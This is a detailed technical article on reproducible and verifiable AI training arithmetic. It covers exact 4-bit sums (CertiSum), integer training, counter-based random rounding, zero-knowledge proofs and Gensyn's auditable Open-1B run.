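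The longest sum that always meets the condition has

2^24 / 144 = 116,508 terms, rounded down.

Hayashi, Hoshino and colleagues (2026) give the general formula in *AWE* and use it to split longer integers into 4-bit floating-point pieces. The 16,384-term sums in Llama 3.1 405B would use at most a seventh of the available range.

In practice, the scales differ from block to block. The common unit has to be small enough for the block with the smallest scale, so numbers in blocks with larger scales become larger whole numbers. If the scales at some positions are eight times the smallest in both rows, the products there can reach 96 × 96 = 9,216 units, and a sum of more than 1,820 of them may not fit in 24 bits. Whether a sum is exact then depends on its numbers. Rhyner and colleagues report that 99.2 percent of the matrix results needed no more than 24 bits over 200 training steps on FineWeb-Edu,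 a collection of educational web pages.

CertiSum also checks that the common unit lies between 2^−126 and 2^103. This rules out subnormal numbers and overflow, which chips handle differently.

#### Checking the condition cheaply

Computing T directly takes as much work as the multiplication itself, so CertiSum first tries upper bounds on T that take less work to compute. If one of these bounds is below 2^24, T is too.

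The row bound uses three figures for each row: the sum of its absolute values (L), its largest absolute value (M) and the sum of its squares (Q). The bound is the smallest of

L_a · M_b, M_a · L_b and √(Q_a · Q_b)

CertiSum collects these figures while it converts the numbers to four bits, and reuses a row's figures for every sum that includes the row. Checking one result takes the same few operations regardless of the row's length.

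If the row bound is too high, CertiSum can compute the same expressions for each block of 32 and add them up. This block bound is more accurate because a large number raises only its own block's part of the sum. If that is still too high, CertiSum computes the tight bound, T itself, by removing all the minus signs and running the multiplication again.

To see the difference, take the rows a = (12, 2, 1, 1) and b = (1, 3, 12, 12), with blocks of two instead of 32:

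| Bound | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Row | Smallest of 16 × 12, 12 × 28 and √(150 × 298) | 192 |
| Block | Smallest of 66, 72 and √(148 × 10) + √(2 × 288) | about 62.5 |
| Tight | 12 + 6 + 12 + 12 | 42 |

The chip may round while it computes the bounds, so CertiSum adds a margin for error. The tight bound needs only a small margin for the final conversion to 16 bits. Its terms are never negative, so a running total that reaches the limit of 2^24 cannot fall back below it. A result clearly under the limit therefore proves that the running total never exceeded it.

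#### Repairing and merging sums

If a result fails the checks, CertiSum recomputes it exactly from the same 4-bit inputs. It can split the sum into pieces short enough to pass, or add the products in 64-bit floating point after checking that every total stays below 2^53. If neither is possible, it uses a Kulisch-style accumulator. An accumulator of eighteen 32-bit words is large enough for sums of more than 33 million MXFP4 products.

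Whether a result passes the checks or needs repair, it ends up as the exact total, rounded once. Two chips can therefore repair different results and still return the same bits. A standard would only have to define the result. Each operator could choose its own bounds and repair methods, and improve them later without invalidating old records.

When several chips share a sum, as in the all-reduce of gradients, CertiSum sends each partial total exactly, as a whole-number multiple of a common unit. It rounds only the final total. Suppose one chip's partial total is 2^24 + 1 and another's is −2^24. If the first chip rounded its total to 32-bit floating point before sending it, the 1 would disappear and the final answer would be 0 instead of 1.

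Exact addition gives matching results only if the chips add the same numbers, and in MXFP4 the layout can change those numbers. Suppose two chips split a row of 80 numbers equally. On a single chip, numbers 33 to 64 would form a block, but if each of the two chips forms its own blocks, the second chip's first block contains numbers 41 to 72. Number 50 then shares its scale with different neighbors and may round to a different 4-bit value. CertiSum prevents this by assigning each number to a block according to its position in the whole tensor (the full array of numbers before any division among chips). The boundaries between chips must then fall on multiples of 32, so the operator would have to divide the row in the example after number 32 or 64. Boundaries between parts of a batch that one chip processes in turn must also fall on multiples of 32, because the gradients for the weights add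 up contributions from every token.

### The rest of the training step

The attention layers need more than exact addition. The usual fast method subtracts the largest score seen so far from each score before taking exponentials, so the intermediate values depend on the order in which the chip processes the text. CertiSum fixes a reference for each row in advance, based on blocks at set positions, and skips blocks whose weights would be negligible in comparison. It sums the numerator and denominator of the weighted average exactly and rounds once, after dividing.

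The exponentials also have to match, which is easier than usual because only their 4-bit values matter. On NVIDIA's GB200, CertiSum finds the right value by comparing each input with a list of thresholds. On the MI350X, it uses the chip's built-in exponential, which has been checked to produce the same 4-bit values for all inputs that can occur.

Everything else still needs rules like those in RepOps and RepDL. For their tests, Rhyner and colleagues used shared lookup tables for two common functions, specified every rounding in the loss and the optimizer, and computed logarithms on the host processor. A standard based on CertiSum would have to include these definitions, as well as the fixed reference and the rule for skipping blocks in attention. A prover who added CertiSum to an existing design could not expect the same weights as before, because the attention layers would compute something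 slightly different.

Special values also need rules. Floating point has a +0 and a −0 with different bits, so CertiSum always returns zero with a plus sign. Ahrens and colleagues note that IEEE 754 also allows several bit patterns for "not a number", the result of an invalid operation, so two correct programs could produce different hashes after an error.

### Tests on AMD and NVIDIA chips

Rhyner and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B-Base for 200 steps on the MI350X and the GB200, using one chip of each type and then four of each. They did this once with FineWeb-Edu and once with a collection of source code. All runs started from the same weights and read the same text in the same order.

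The losses, which measure the error of the model's predictions, and the fingerprints of the tensors matched bit for bit at every step. The hashes of the final weights and optimizer values also matched. When the researchers used each vendor's own matrix multiplication instead, the losses differed starting at the first step. The typical difference was 0.75 percent on web text and 1.19 percent on code, and the largest was 20.1 percent.

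This is direct evidence that two makers' chips can train a language model to identical bits while using their matrix units. The test was small, though. Each run covered about 820,000 tokens, at 4,096 per step, while a frontier model trains on trillions. The comparison between makers also did not test the exact merging of partial sums from different chips, because even in the four-chip runs each chip computed complete sums for its share of the results.

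A separate experiment did test merging, but only on AMD chips. The researchers stopped the training every 40 steps and continued it with a different layout:

1. one chip
2. four chips, each with its own part of the batch
3. two chips, each with its own part of every text
4. four chips that shared each layer
5. two chips, each with its own part of the batch

The losses matched those of an uninterrupted one-chip run at all 200 steps, and the saved weights and optimizer values matched too. So a verifier with one chip could have replayed a segment that the prover ran on four. Without exact sums, the program diverged at step 41, right after the first change of layout, and its loss later differed by up to 4.2 percent.

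CertiSum also passed the 32-question test that deterministic 16-bit arithmetic had failed. All the answers, and the probabilities behind every generated token, stayed the same with batching and with four GPUs.

### The time it adds

Rhyner and colleagues measured CertiSum's overhead on AMD chips by comparing it with a program of the same structure that did not use exact sums. For the larger inputs, CertiSum increased the time per training step by 11.8 to 60.5 percent. The table shows some of the results.

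| Layout and input | Qwen3, 8 billion | Qwen3, 14 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip, four texts of 4,096 tokens | 57% | Out of memory | 49% |
| Four chips sharing each layer, one text of 16,384 tokens | 12% | 38% | 12% |
| Four chips sharing each text, one text of 16,384 tokens | 39% | 60% | 33% |
| Four chips, each with four texts of 4,096 tokens | 16% | 31% | 12% |

For smaller inputs, the range was 15.4 to 77.3 percent, probably because launching the extra checks takes a fixed amount of time for each multiplication. The two programs also differed in how the chips communicated and in their clock speeds, so these figures don't measure the effect of exactness alone.

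On the larger inputs, CertiSum was no slower than ordinary 16-bit training and up to 1.24 times as fast, because it uses the 4-bit format. For a developer switching from 16-bit training to MXFP4, the exact sums would offset some or all of the speedup from the new format. Developers who already train in four bits would have no such speedup to offset the overhead, so their training would slow by the full amount.

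The checks save less work than one might expect from the 99.2 percent figure. In the forward pass, the matrix unit handled 89 to 99 percent of the results in the model's ordinary layers, and fewer than 1 percent of those needed repair. But attention and nearly all the weight gradients skip the fast multiplication and use slower exact programs. These calculations account for 46 to 68 percent of the matrix arithmetic in a training step, so faster exact programs would probably reduce the overhead more than better bounds.

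The overhead also depends on the data, so a prover could not calculate the overhead of compliance from the size of the model alone. Switching from web text to source code increased CertiSum's time per step by 16 to 22 percent, but changed that of the ordinary programs by less than half a percent.

### Conditions a chip has to meet

CertiSum's proof of exactness assumes that the matrix unit returns the exact sum whenever a 32-bit number can hold it. A unit that cuts off digits outside a window must therefore keep at least 24 significant bits. A 4-bit unit with a window as narrow as the one for 8-bit numbers on NVIDIA's H100 could lose digits even when T is below 2^24. The checks would not detect this, and an honest prover's hashes would not match. Rhyner and colleagues say that users must validate the assumption for each program on each kind of chip.

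They tested only the MI350X and the GB200, and reported no timings for the GB200. There are no tests on Huawei's Ascend chips. In principle, a chip without MXFP4 circuits could still conform, because the standard would define results rather than instructions. Each product is a small whole number times a power-of-two scale, so the chip could sum each block in integers and add the block totals in a long accumulator. It is unknown how slow this would be on an Ascend chip.

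The method also depends on using numbers with few bits. Rhyner and colleagues expect it to extend to the 6-bit format of the same family and to NVFP4, NVIDIA's own 4-bit format, once someone works out the bounds and writes the programs. In the family's 8-bit format, sums would pass the checks less often, so more of the work would move to the slow exact programs. Bfloat16 would be harder still, because it has a wide range of exponents and no shared scales.

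## Training in integers and fixed point

CertiSum has to check whether each floating-point sum is exact. A standard can avoid that check by doing the sums in integers, because adding two integers never rounds. Training still needs some rounding to keep the numbers short, but that rounding happens only at known points between the sums, where the standard can prescribe it.

### Fixed-point numbers and scale factors

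A fixed-point number is an integer that counts multiples of an agreed unit, the scale factor. With a scale factor of 1/64, the integer 45 stands for 45/64, or about 0.7. Engineers call the conversion of ordinary numbers into such integers quantization. For signed 8-bit integers, a common rule is

q = clip(round(x / s), −127, 127)

Here x is the original number, s is the scale factor, and "clip" replaces any value outside the range with the range's nearest endpoint. The program normally picks s so that the largest number in a group just fits in the range.

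Suppose a group contains 1.9, −0.6 and 0.01. A scale factor of 1/64 turns them into 122, −38 and 1, which stand for about 1.906, −0.594 and 0.016. If the 1.9 were 19 instead, the smallest power of two that works as a scale factor would be 1/4, and the other two numbers would become −2 and 0. One outlier therefore removes most of the precision from the other numbers in its group. Language models produce many outliers, which is the main reason AI developers have preferred floating point.

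In a sum of products, the scale factors can wait until the end:

a_1·b_1 + … + a_n·b_n = s_a · s_b · (q_1·r_1 + … + q_n·r_n)

where q_i and r_i are the integers that stand for a_i and b_i. The chip can add the integer products in any order and grouping, as long as the total never outgrows its register.

### How long a sum can be

Chips usually add 8-bit products in a 32-bit integer register, which holds totals up to 2^31 − 1. The largest possible product is −128 × −128, or 2^14. The number of products that always fit is therefore

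(2^31 − 1) / 2^14 = 131,071, rounded down.

The 16,384-term sums in Llama 3.1 405B use at most an eighth of the range of a 32-bit total. In the backward pass, the gradient for each weight is a sum over tokens, so the number of terms depends on the batch size. When Donaghy and colleagues trained Open-1B, each GPU processed 16,384 tokens at a time, and a sum over that many tokens also uses at most an eighth of the range. But for most of the run, one training step covered 4,718,592 tokens, 36 times as many as a 32-bit total can hold without risk of overflow.

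A 64-bit register would have room for the sum of more than 500 trillion products. To use it for the whole batch, the chips would need to express all their partial totals in the same unit. This is easy if every scale factor is a power of two, because a program can then change units by shifting bits. Otherwise, the standard can let each chip add up a small part of the batch in integers, and can prescribe the order in which the parts are combined in floating point.

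The result also depends on how a chip handles overflow. Some instructions saturate, returning the largest value the register can hold, while others wrap around to the negative end. In 8 bits, saturating addition gives 27 for (100 + 100) − 100 but 100 for 100 + (100 − 100). Wrapping addition gives 100 both times. Wrapped totals always match across chips, but if the true total doesn't fit, every chip gets the same wrong number. A standard should therefore limit the length of its sums and require wrapping in case a program exceeds the limit.

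Scale factors also limit the freedom to reorder additions. When every block of 32 numbers has its own scale factor, as in MXFP4, the totals of different blocks are in different units. If the chip adds these totals in ordinary floating point, the result again depends on the order. The standard would then need to specify a fixed order or an exact method like CertiSum's for that last stage.

### Replacing the rest of the floating-point arithmetic

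"Integer training" often means only that the matrix multiplications use integers. Open-1B, for example, keeps floating point for its normalization layers (which rescale a layer's outputs to a standard size), softmax (which turns attention scores into weights), loss and optimizer. A standard for such a recipe still needs all the conventions for single operations that RepOps and RepDL use.

The survey *Low-Precision Training of Large Language Models* (2025) explains why these parts are hard to convert. Normalization relies on divisions and statistics that work poorly with coarse integers, and a weight update smaller than one unit disappears.

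In *Memory-Efficient Integer-Only Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Shalby, Pittorino and Roveri (2026) train image models using only integer arithmetic. They store weights, gradients and activations (the numbers passed between layers) as 8-bit integers with a shared power-of-two scale factor. After computing a set of sums, the program finds the largest and shifts them all right until they fit in 8 bits again.

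| Part of training | Integer replacement |
|---|---|
| Scale factors | Powers of two, so multiplying numbers only adds their exponents |
| Division by a constant D | Multiplication by a stored integer close to 2^k / D, then a shift by k places |
| Softmax | Subtract the largest score, look up each exponential in a table, multiply by an integer reciprocal of their sum |
| Normalization | Integer products and sums, with division as above |
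| GELU, a curve applied to each number | One table for the curve and one for its slope |
| Optimizer | Gradient descent with momentum, with each coefficient stored as an integer over a power of two, such as 230/256 for 0.9 |

The tables are small because an 8-bit number has only 256 values, and only about 30 scale factors occur in practice. The program fills them in when it starts, and two math libraries might fill them in differently, so a treaty standard should publish the contents.

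The standard would also have to fix which numbers share a scale factor in every layout, as CertiSum does for its blocks. If those numbers are spread over several chips, the chips can still find the same maximum, since finding it involves no rounding.

The optimizer is the biggest gap. Developers usually train language models with Adam or a variant of it, which needs square roots and divisions. A standard could define an integer square root in one line, but Shalby and colleagues say both operations make scale factors harder to track. They leave Adam and language models to future work.

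Integer versions of softmax, normalization and activation functions already work in trained language models. *LLM Inference in a Flash!* (2026) describes a version of Llama-3.1-8B that computes all three with integer polynomials. The first attempt produced outputs that were not valid numbers. After the developers used 16 bits instead of 8 for the inputs to softmax and normalization, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) was 7.58, only 0.035 above that of the 16-bit floating-point version.

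*Sable* (2026) nearly provides the text of a standard, again for finished models. It defines every operation of the 64-layer model Qwen2.5-32B as an exact integer formula, and a published hash fixes every constant and table entry. A training standard could take the same form, with definitions added for the backward pass and the optimizer.

### Accuracy, from image classifiers to language models

Integer training began with small image networks. Shalby and colleagues trace it to WAGE, a 2018 method by Wu and colleagues that was among the first to convert weights, activations, gradients and errors together into short integers. WAGE avoided normalization by multiplying by constants. In 2022, Wang and colleagues published NITI, which also updates the weights in integers. NITI uses one scale factor per layer, so small gradients are lost when the layer also has large ones. In practice, it worked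 only up to AlexNet, an image network from 2012.

Ghaffari and colleagues, also in 2022, came close to the accuracy of floating point on larger models. However, their code repeatedly converted numbers back to floating point and used a floating-point softmax. Shalby and colleagues removed these exceptions, with little loss on ordinary image networks but a larger one on vision transformers (ViT), the design closest to a language model:

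| Model and test | 32-bit floating point | Ghaffari and colleagues | Shalby and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | 94.8% | 94.7% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 70.6% | 69.3% | 69.4% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.7% | | 76.4% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 94.7% | | 91.5% |
| ViT-Ti, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | | 88.0% |
| ViT-B, fine-tuned, CIFAR-10 | 99.1% | 98.8% | 96.1% |

Part of the improvement over NITI comes from giving each channel's momentum its own scale factor. Without this, accuracy fell by 0.9 points on ResNet-18 and 2.7 points on ViT-Ti.

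For language models, the best evidence covers only matrix multiplication. In *INT v.s. FP*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters in bfloat16, 8-bit floating point (MXFP8) and 8-bit integers (MXINT8). Both 8-bit formats use one scale factor for every 32 numbers.

| Model | Training tokens | Loss in bfloat16 | Loss in MXFP8 | Loss in MXINT8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
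| 1 billion parameters | 100 billion | 2.6727 | 2.6767 | 2.6758 |
| 3 billion parameters | 200 billion | 2.4794 | 2.4821 | 2.4812 |

The integers did slightly better than 8-bit floating point, and both came very close to bfloat16. Average scores on six reasoning tests were also nearly the same.

Much of this is due to the small blocks. An 8-bit floating-point format uses some of its bits for range, which helps only if the numbers in a group differ greatly in size. Chen and colleagues calculated that 8-bit integers are more accurate when the largest number in a group is less than 7.55 times the typical size. In tensors from Llama-3.1-8B, the upper-quartile ratio was 11.97 for whole channels but only 2.96 for blocks of 32.

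*HyperQuant* (2026) reports a similar pattern for finished models. Integers gave better results than 8-bit floating point after a transformation that spreads outliers over many numbers, but worse results on untransformed activations.

Open-1B's training loss ended about 0.2 above that of a bfloat16 version, a far larger gap. Its scale factors cover whole channels or tensors, which may account for some of the difference. Evidence for 8-bit floating point also comes from larger runs, such as the 8-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens in *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8* (2025).

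Chen and colleagues also found that a standard should ban the value −128. Signed 8-bit integers run from −128 to 127, and using the extra negative value gave the gradients a lasting negative bias that harmed training. The ban has almost no downside, and it slightly raises the maximum length of a sum, to 133,144 products.

### Rounding at random

Many low-precision recipes round at random on purpose. Suppose a weight can change only in whole units, and each of eight updates is 3/8 of a unit. Rounding to nearest turns every update into zero, so the weight never moves. Stochastic rounding moves it by one unit with a probability of 3/8 each time, which gives the right total of three units on average. For a program that drops the last S bits of an integer x, the rule is

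rounded x = floor((x + U) / 2^S)

where U is a random integer from 0 to 2^S − 1.

Stochastic rounding can matter a lot for accuracy. When Shalby and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ordinary rounding, accuracy fell from 94.7 to 89.3 percent. NVIDIA's recipe for 4-bit training, in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), also uses stochastic rounding for gradients. A standard that banned it would exclude some of the recipes that make short formats work.

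Stochastic rounding is reproducible if every chip uses the same U for the same number. Donaghy and colleagues point out that this requires a counter-based generator, which computes each random value directly from a seed and a position. An ordinary generator produces its values in sequence, so the U that a number gets depends on how many numbers the program has already rounded. Shalby and colleagues keep one sequential generator for each tensor, so two chips that processed a tensor's elements in different orders could give the same element different random values.

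The position has to be the element's place in the whole tensor, since its place in one chip's share changes with the layout. The inputs that determine U should also include the training step and the particular rounding operation, so that the program doesn't reuse the same random values. The value being rounded, x, also has to match across chips to the last bit. Integer sums guarantee this, but a floating-point sum that differs slightly between chips can round to a different unit even with the same U.

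### Fixed point in proofs of training

Cryptographers prefer fixed point for a separate reason. A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover show that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing secret inputs, such as a model's weights. A state could use one to prove facts about a training run without letting its rival replay the run.

The usual proof systems work in a finite field, which means they add and multiply whole numbers modulo a prime. This arithmetic is exact and associative, so it suits fixed-point numbers, but floating-point rounding is much harder to express in it. Developers have therefore converted models to fixed point before proving anything about them. VeriLoRA, for example, proves single steps of fine-tuning for models with up to 13 billion parameters and takes about 250 seconds per step.

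If the GPUs trained in floating point, however, a fixed-point proof concerns a different calculation from the one they performed. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that this gap is acceptable for inference but not for verifying training. In June 2026 they proposed to prove the bfloat16 and 32-bit floating-point operations directly:

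1. Before training, the prover publishes hashes of the model's design, the data and the initial weights.
2. During training, it publishes hashes of intermediate results, while a device trusted by the auditor records the traffic between machines.
3. When the auditor picks a step, the prover runs it again and feeds the intermediate numbers to a proof program.
4. The proof program checks that the numbers match the published hashes, then recomputes a random sample of them.

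The sampling is meant to keep the overhead low, since the proof program never repeats the whole step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the scheme would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training. They cite Baker and colleagues' earlier estimate that existing proof methods multiply that cost by about 500,000. The sampling scheme is still a design, with thirteen open problems and about three years of work before a usable prototype.

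Direct proofs would not need a shared arithmetic for all chips, but the prover's run would have to be repeatable on its own hardware. The proof program would also have to reproduce the rounding inside each kind of matrix unit, which manufacturers mostly don't document. If the parties trained in integers instead, the GPUs and the proof could use the same arithmetic, as they do for inference in *Sable*.

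### Chip makers' shift to short floating-point formats

An integer standard depends on chips that multiply integers quickly, and NVIDIA has cut back on this. Teng-Ruei Chen (2026), in *Spec Sheets Are Not Kernels*, collected the company's published peak speeds, shown here in trillions of operations per second:

| Chip | 8-bit floating point | 8-bit integers |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | 1,979 | 1,979 |
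| B200 | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| B300 | 4,500 | 150 |

On the B300, integer arithmetic runs at one-thirtieth the speed of floating point. The chip's newest matrix instructions have no integer version, so programs must use an older instruction. NVIDIA's kernel library builds no 8-bit integer kernels for the newest instructions on this chip, and the inference program vLLM by default loads an 8-bit integer model and then stops with an error. Teng-Ruei Chen says researchers working on the Ozaki scheme expect reduced integer speed on NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin, as well. *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization* (2026) gives Rubin's published peak for 8-bit floating point as 17,500.

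The energy and chip area that integer circuits need don't explain this. Chen and colleagues estimate that MXINT8 circuits would use 37 percent less energy than MXFP8 circuits at the same speed, and 21 percent less chip area.

An integer standard could favor one side of a treaty. Huawei's Ascend 910B3 multiplies 8-bit integers directly, so a party with B300s might have to train on slower circuits than its rival. That party could avoid most of the slowdown by computing the integer products on the B300's 4-bit floating-point units.

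#### Exact 8-bit products on 4-bit units

*DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) describes how to write any integer in base 13, using the doubled 4-bit values (0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 12, with either sign) as digits. For example, 100 is 8 × 13 − 4. An 8-bit integer needs up to three digits, so multiplying two matrices takes nine 4-bit matrix products, one for each pair of digits.

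Hayashi and colleagues reduced this to six by giving the digits the weights 1, 29 and 37 instead of 1, 13 and 169. They write the two numbers as

a = a_0 + 29·a_1 + 37·a_2

b = b_0 + 29·b_1 + 37·b_2

and choose digits whose pairwise sums are also permitted 4-bit values. Then, with P_ii = a_i·b_i and P_ij = (a_i + a_j)·(b_i + b_j),

a·b = −65·P_00 − 261·P_11 + 259·P_22 + 29·P_01 + 37·P_02 + 1073·P_12

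For example, 100 and 50 are written with the digits (−3, 1, 2) and (0, 3, −1). The six products, in the order of the formula, are 0, 3, −2, −6, 1 and 6, which the formula combines to give 5,000. For matrices, each P becomes a matrix product. The method covers −127 to 127, which is another reason to ban −128.

At published peak speeds, the method with six products would give the B300 2,250 trillion exact 8-bit operations per second, which is 15 times its integer speed and half its 8-bit floating-point speed. On a B200, the method would run at a third of the built-in integer unit's speed, so there is no reason to use it there. These figures leave out the time to split the numbers and recombine the results, which Hayashi and colleagues did not measure.

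Like CertiSum, this method needs a 4-bit unit that adds whole numbers up to 2^24 without rounding. According to *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (2026), NVIDIA's documentation does not guarantee this for the newest matrix instructions on the B200 and B300. A test on a B200 using 8-bit floating-point inputs, with totals up to that limit, found no error, but the test has not been run on a B300.

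## A complete audited training run, Open-1B

Gensyn has used one shared arithmetic for a complete training run. In September 2026 it released Open-1B, a small language model, with everything an outsider needs to replay any step of its training. Donaghy and colleagues call it the first fully auditable open-source language model.

| | Open-1B |
|---|---|
| Size | 1.61 billion parameters in 24 layers |
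| Training text | 400 billion tokens, about 80 percent from web pages |
| Hardware | 48 NVIDIA H100s in six Google Cloud machines (nodes) |
| Length | 80,957 steps in 27.8 days of training, spread over 29.5 days |
| Tokens per step | 3.1 million at first, 4.7 million for most of the run, 9.4 million for the last tenth |
| Published | Data, training code, a checkpoint every 100 steps, a hash for every step, a replay program |

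The replay program runs on NVIDIA and Apple GPUs and on x86 and ARM CPUs. It does not support AMD GPUs or Huawei's Ascend chips, so a party with only those accelerators would have to replay on its CPUs until someone wrote kernels for them.

RepOps fixes the result of each operation. Replaying a whole step also requires the same text, the same random numbers and the same order of addition across 48 GPUs.

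### One stream of text for any cluster

In an ordinary training program, the number of GPUs affects which texts the model sees at which step. Open-1B instead defines one long sequence of text windows, W0, W1, W2 and so on, before it divides any work among GPUs. Three random number generators determine the sequence:

1. The first picks the source of the next document, such as web pages or computer code.
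2. The second shuffles the files within each source.
3. The third shuffles the documents within each file.

The program joins the chosen documents end to end and cuts the result into windows of 4,097 tokens. The model takes the first 4,096 as input and predicts the token that follows each one, so each window needs one extra token.

The seeds for the generators come from the training seed, 42, and from labels such as the source's name and the file's number. Gensyn used SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash, to convert names to numbers because Python's built-in hash function gives a different result each time the program starts.

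Only then does the program divide the work. With R GPUs, GPU number r takes window m if

m mod R = r

With 48 GPUs, GPU 5 takes windows 5, 53, 101 and so on. With 24 GPUs, it would also take windows 29, 77 and so on, but each step would still cover the same windows. A small record of the position in the stream stores how many documents the program has used from each source, the state of the first generator, and any tokens left over from the last cut. A restarted run or a replay continues from this record.

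This makes the text independent of the cluster's size, but the weights still depend on it because the program groups the gradients by GPU when it adds them. A prover who halved the cluster mid-run would get different bits from one who kept it whole, so the verifier would need to know when the change happened. The exact sums in CertiSum avoid this dependence.

#### Random numbers from a seed and a position

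The model's initial weights are also random. Gensyn generated them with Philox, a counter-based generator of the kind that reproducible stochastic rounding needs. Any machine can therefore compute any part of a weight matrix from the seed and that part's position, without computing the rest.

Gensyn kept other randomness out of the recipe. Open-1B uses no dropout, a common technique that switches off random parts of the network during training, and no random rounding. Someone replaying a step from the middle of the run therefore needs the right text but no new random values for the arithmetic.

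### Adding the gradients of 48 GPUs

For most of the run, a step consists of 288 small batches of 16,384 tokens, six for each GPU. The cluster combines their gradients at three levels, and each level needs its own fixed order.

Each GPU first processes its six batches one after another and adds up their gradients in that order.

The eight GPUs in a node then combine their totals. Each GPU is responsible for one-eighth of the weights, so it needs only that eighth of the total gradient. NVIDIA's communication library would normally pick the order of these sums to suit the hardware. Gensyn replaced this step with two simpler ones. First, the GPUs send one another the pieces they need, which involves no arithmetic. Each GPU then adds the eight contributions to its own piece in order of GPU number.

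Last comes the all-reduce between the six nodes. They exchange totals in pairs, then pairs exchange with pairs. If n0 to n5 are the six nodes' average gradients, the result is

g = (1/6) · [((n0 + n1) + (n2 + n3)) + (n4 + n5)]

Two nodes that exchange totals get the same bits even if one computes a + b and the other b + a, because swapping two numbers never changes their floating-point sum. The result can differ only when three or more numbers are grouped differently.

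The Open-1B article describes this step inconsistently. Its pseudocode adds the smallest blocks first, while the text beside it puts the largest first. With seven nodes, which would form blocks of four, two and one, the two orders can give different bits, so a standard would have to specify one. Gensyn's run had six nodes, which form only a block of four and a block of two. There is only one way to add two blocks, so the run's hashes don't depend on which description is right.

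### Replaying a step on one machine

After every step, each GPU in the cluster hashed its data, its gradients, and its share of the weights and optimizer values. To check a step, an auditor reproduces those hashes on one machine by doing the work of all 48 GPUs in turn:

1. Load a checkpoint, which holds the weights, the optimizer's two running averages for each weight, and the position in the text stream.
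2. Rebuild the 1,152 windows of text that belong to the step.
3. Take the place of GPU 0. Run its six batches and add up their gradients, each multiplied by 1/6.
4. Do the same for GPU 1 and add its total to the first. Continue through GPU 7, then multiply by 1/8. This is the average for the first node.
5. Repeat for the other five nodes.
6. Combine the six averages in the grouping shown above and multiply by 1/6.
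7. Update the weights, hash the result and compare it with the published hash.

To save memory, the replay program combines gradients as soon as the tree allows instead of storing all six until the end. When node 1 is done, the program adds its average gradient to node 0's. It then keeps node 2's average until node 3 is done, adds those two, and adds their sum to that of the first pair. The program moves waiting results to disk, so it holds only the two gradients it is adding in memory. At four bytes per number, each takes up about 6.4 gigabytes, so a well-equipped personal computer can hold both.

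Time is the bigger obstacle. In Gensyn's tests, a node of eight H100s processed 42,100 tokens per second. At the same speed per chip, one H100 would need about 15 minutes to replay a typical step and nearly two and a half years to replay the whole run. The checkpoints are 100 steps apart, so an auditor checking step 12,399 must start from step 12,300, which would take one H100 about a day. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many volunteers to check a few steps each. Each step starts from the state in which the previous one ended, so volunteers who together confirmed all 80,957 steps would have confirmed the whole run.

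Each checkpoint takes up about 16 gigabytes, because it stores two bytes per parameter for the weights and eight for the optimizer's averages. The full set of checkpoints takes up about 13 terabytes.

A replay also has to skip the same updates as the original run. The program skipped five updates whenever the overall size of the gradient rose above 5, which happened twice, near steps 1,800 and 43,700. The size is computed from a long sum, so without a fixed order of addition, two machines could get slightly different results. If those results fell on opposite sides of 5, only one machine would skip the updates, and the two would go on to train different models.

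### Two failures of the 8-bit recipe

Gensyn chose 8-bit integers for speed and used them for the main matrix multiplications of each layer, in both the forward and the backward pass. The output layer, which scores all 128,256 possible next tokens, stays in bfloat16.

Gradients were the hardest to convert because of their outliers. Before multiplying two matrices A and B in the backward pass, the program therefore rotates both with a matrix H that leaves the exact product unchanged:

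(A·H) · (Hᵀ·B) = A·B

With a suitable H, the four numbers 8, 0, 0, 0 become 4, 4, 4, 4. Every entry is now moderate in size, so the 8-bit grid can represent them well. This cut the typical error in the weight gradients from about 5 percent to about 1 percent.

The recipe still failed twice before the final run.

#### Query gradients of zero

Attention layers determine which earlier tokens matter for the current one by comparing a list of numbers called a query with other lists called keys. In an early attempt, the gradients began to grow slowly after about 116 billion tokens. Gensyn found that its 8-bit kernel was returning a gradient of exactly zero for every query, presumably because the true values were too small to represent on the grid. Training compensated by steadily increasing a separate factor that scaled the queries and keys.

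The developers rescaled the gradients inside the kernel and removed the separate factor from the model. In the released run, the backward pass of attention uses bfloat16 and sums the query gradients in 64-bit fixed point, so the order of addition cannot change the result.

A replay would not have caught this error. The faulty kernel gave the same zeros every time, so the hashes would have matched.

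#### A drifting step size

The other failure came much sooner, after about 2,000 steps. The gradients in the first part of the network grew to thousands of times their normal size, while the rest of the network trained normally.

The developers replaced the suspected causes one after another, including the fixed order of addition and the fixed order of the data, but the problem remained. It went away only when they replaced the 8-bit layers with 16-bit ones. This is good evidence that the failure was caused by quantization rather than reproducibility.

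The cause was the step size, another name for the scale factor of the 8-bit numbers. Gensyn had used a known method that learns the step size during training, like a weight. Its optimizer, an Adam variant named AdamW, evens out the size of the updates, so small but consistent gradients can change a number a lot over time. The step size grew until it was larger than the weights, and nearly all the weights rounded to the same few values. The resulting errors distorted the gradients, which moved the step size even further from a suitable value. Developers normally use this method for short fine-tuning runs, which may be why nobody had reported the problem.

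The remedy is to calculate the step size from the current weights at every step:

s = 2 · mean(|w|) / √127

This makes it about 0.18 times the average weight, so the grid extends to about 22 times the average in each direction. The calculation adds about 2 percent to the time per step. Turning quantization off would have added about 70 percent.

Donaghy and colleagues avoided stochastic rounding, which many developers would have tried here, because they would have had to build the counter-based generator into the optimizer.

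### What the run cost

To measure the slowdown, Gensyn trained the same model on the same data with ordinary PyTorch in 16-bit arithmetic. The table shows tokens per second, without hashing.

| Nodes | PyTorch, 16-bit | RepOps, 16-bit | RepOps, 8-bit | PyTorch's lead over 8-bit RepOps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288,000 | 23,600 | 42,100 | 6.8 times |
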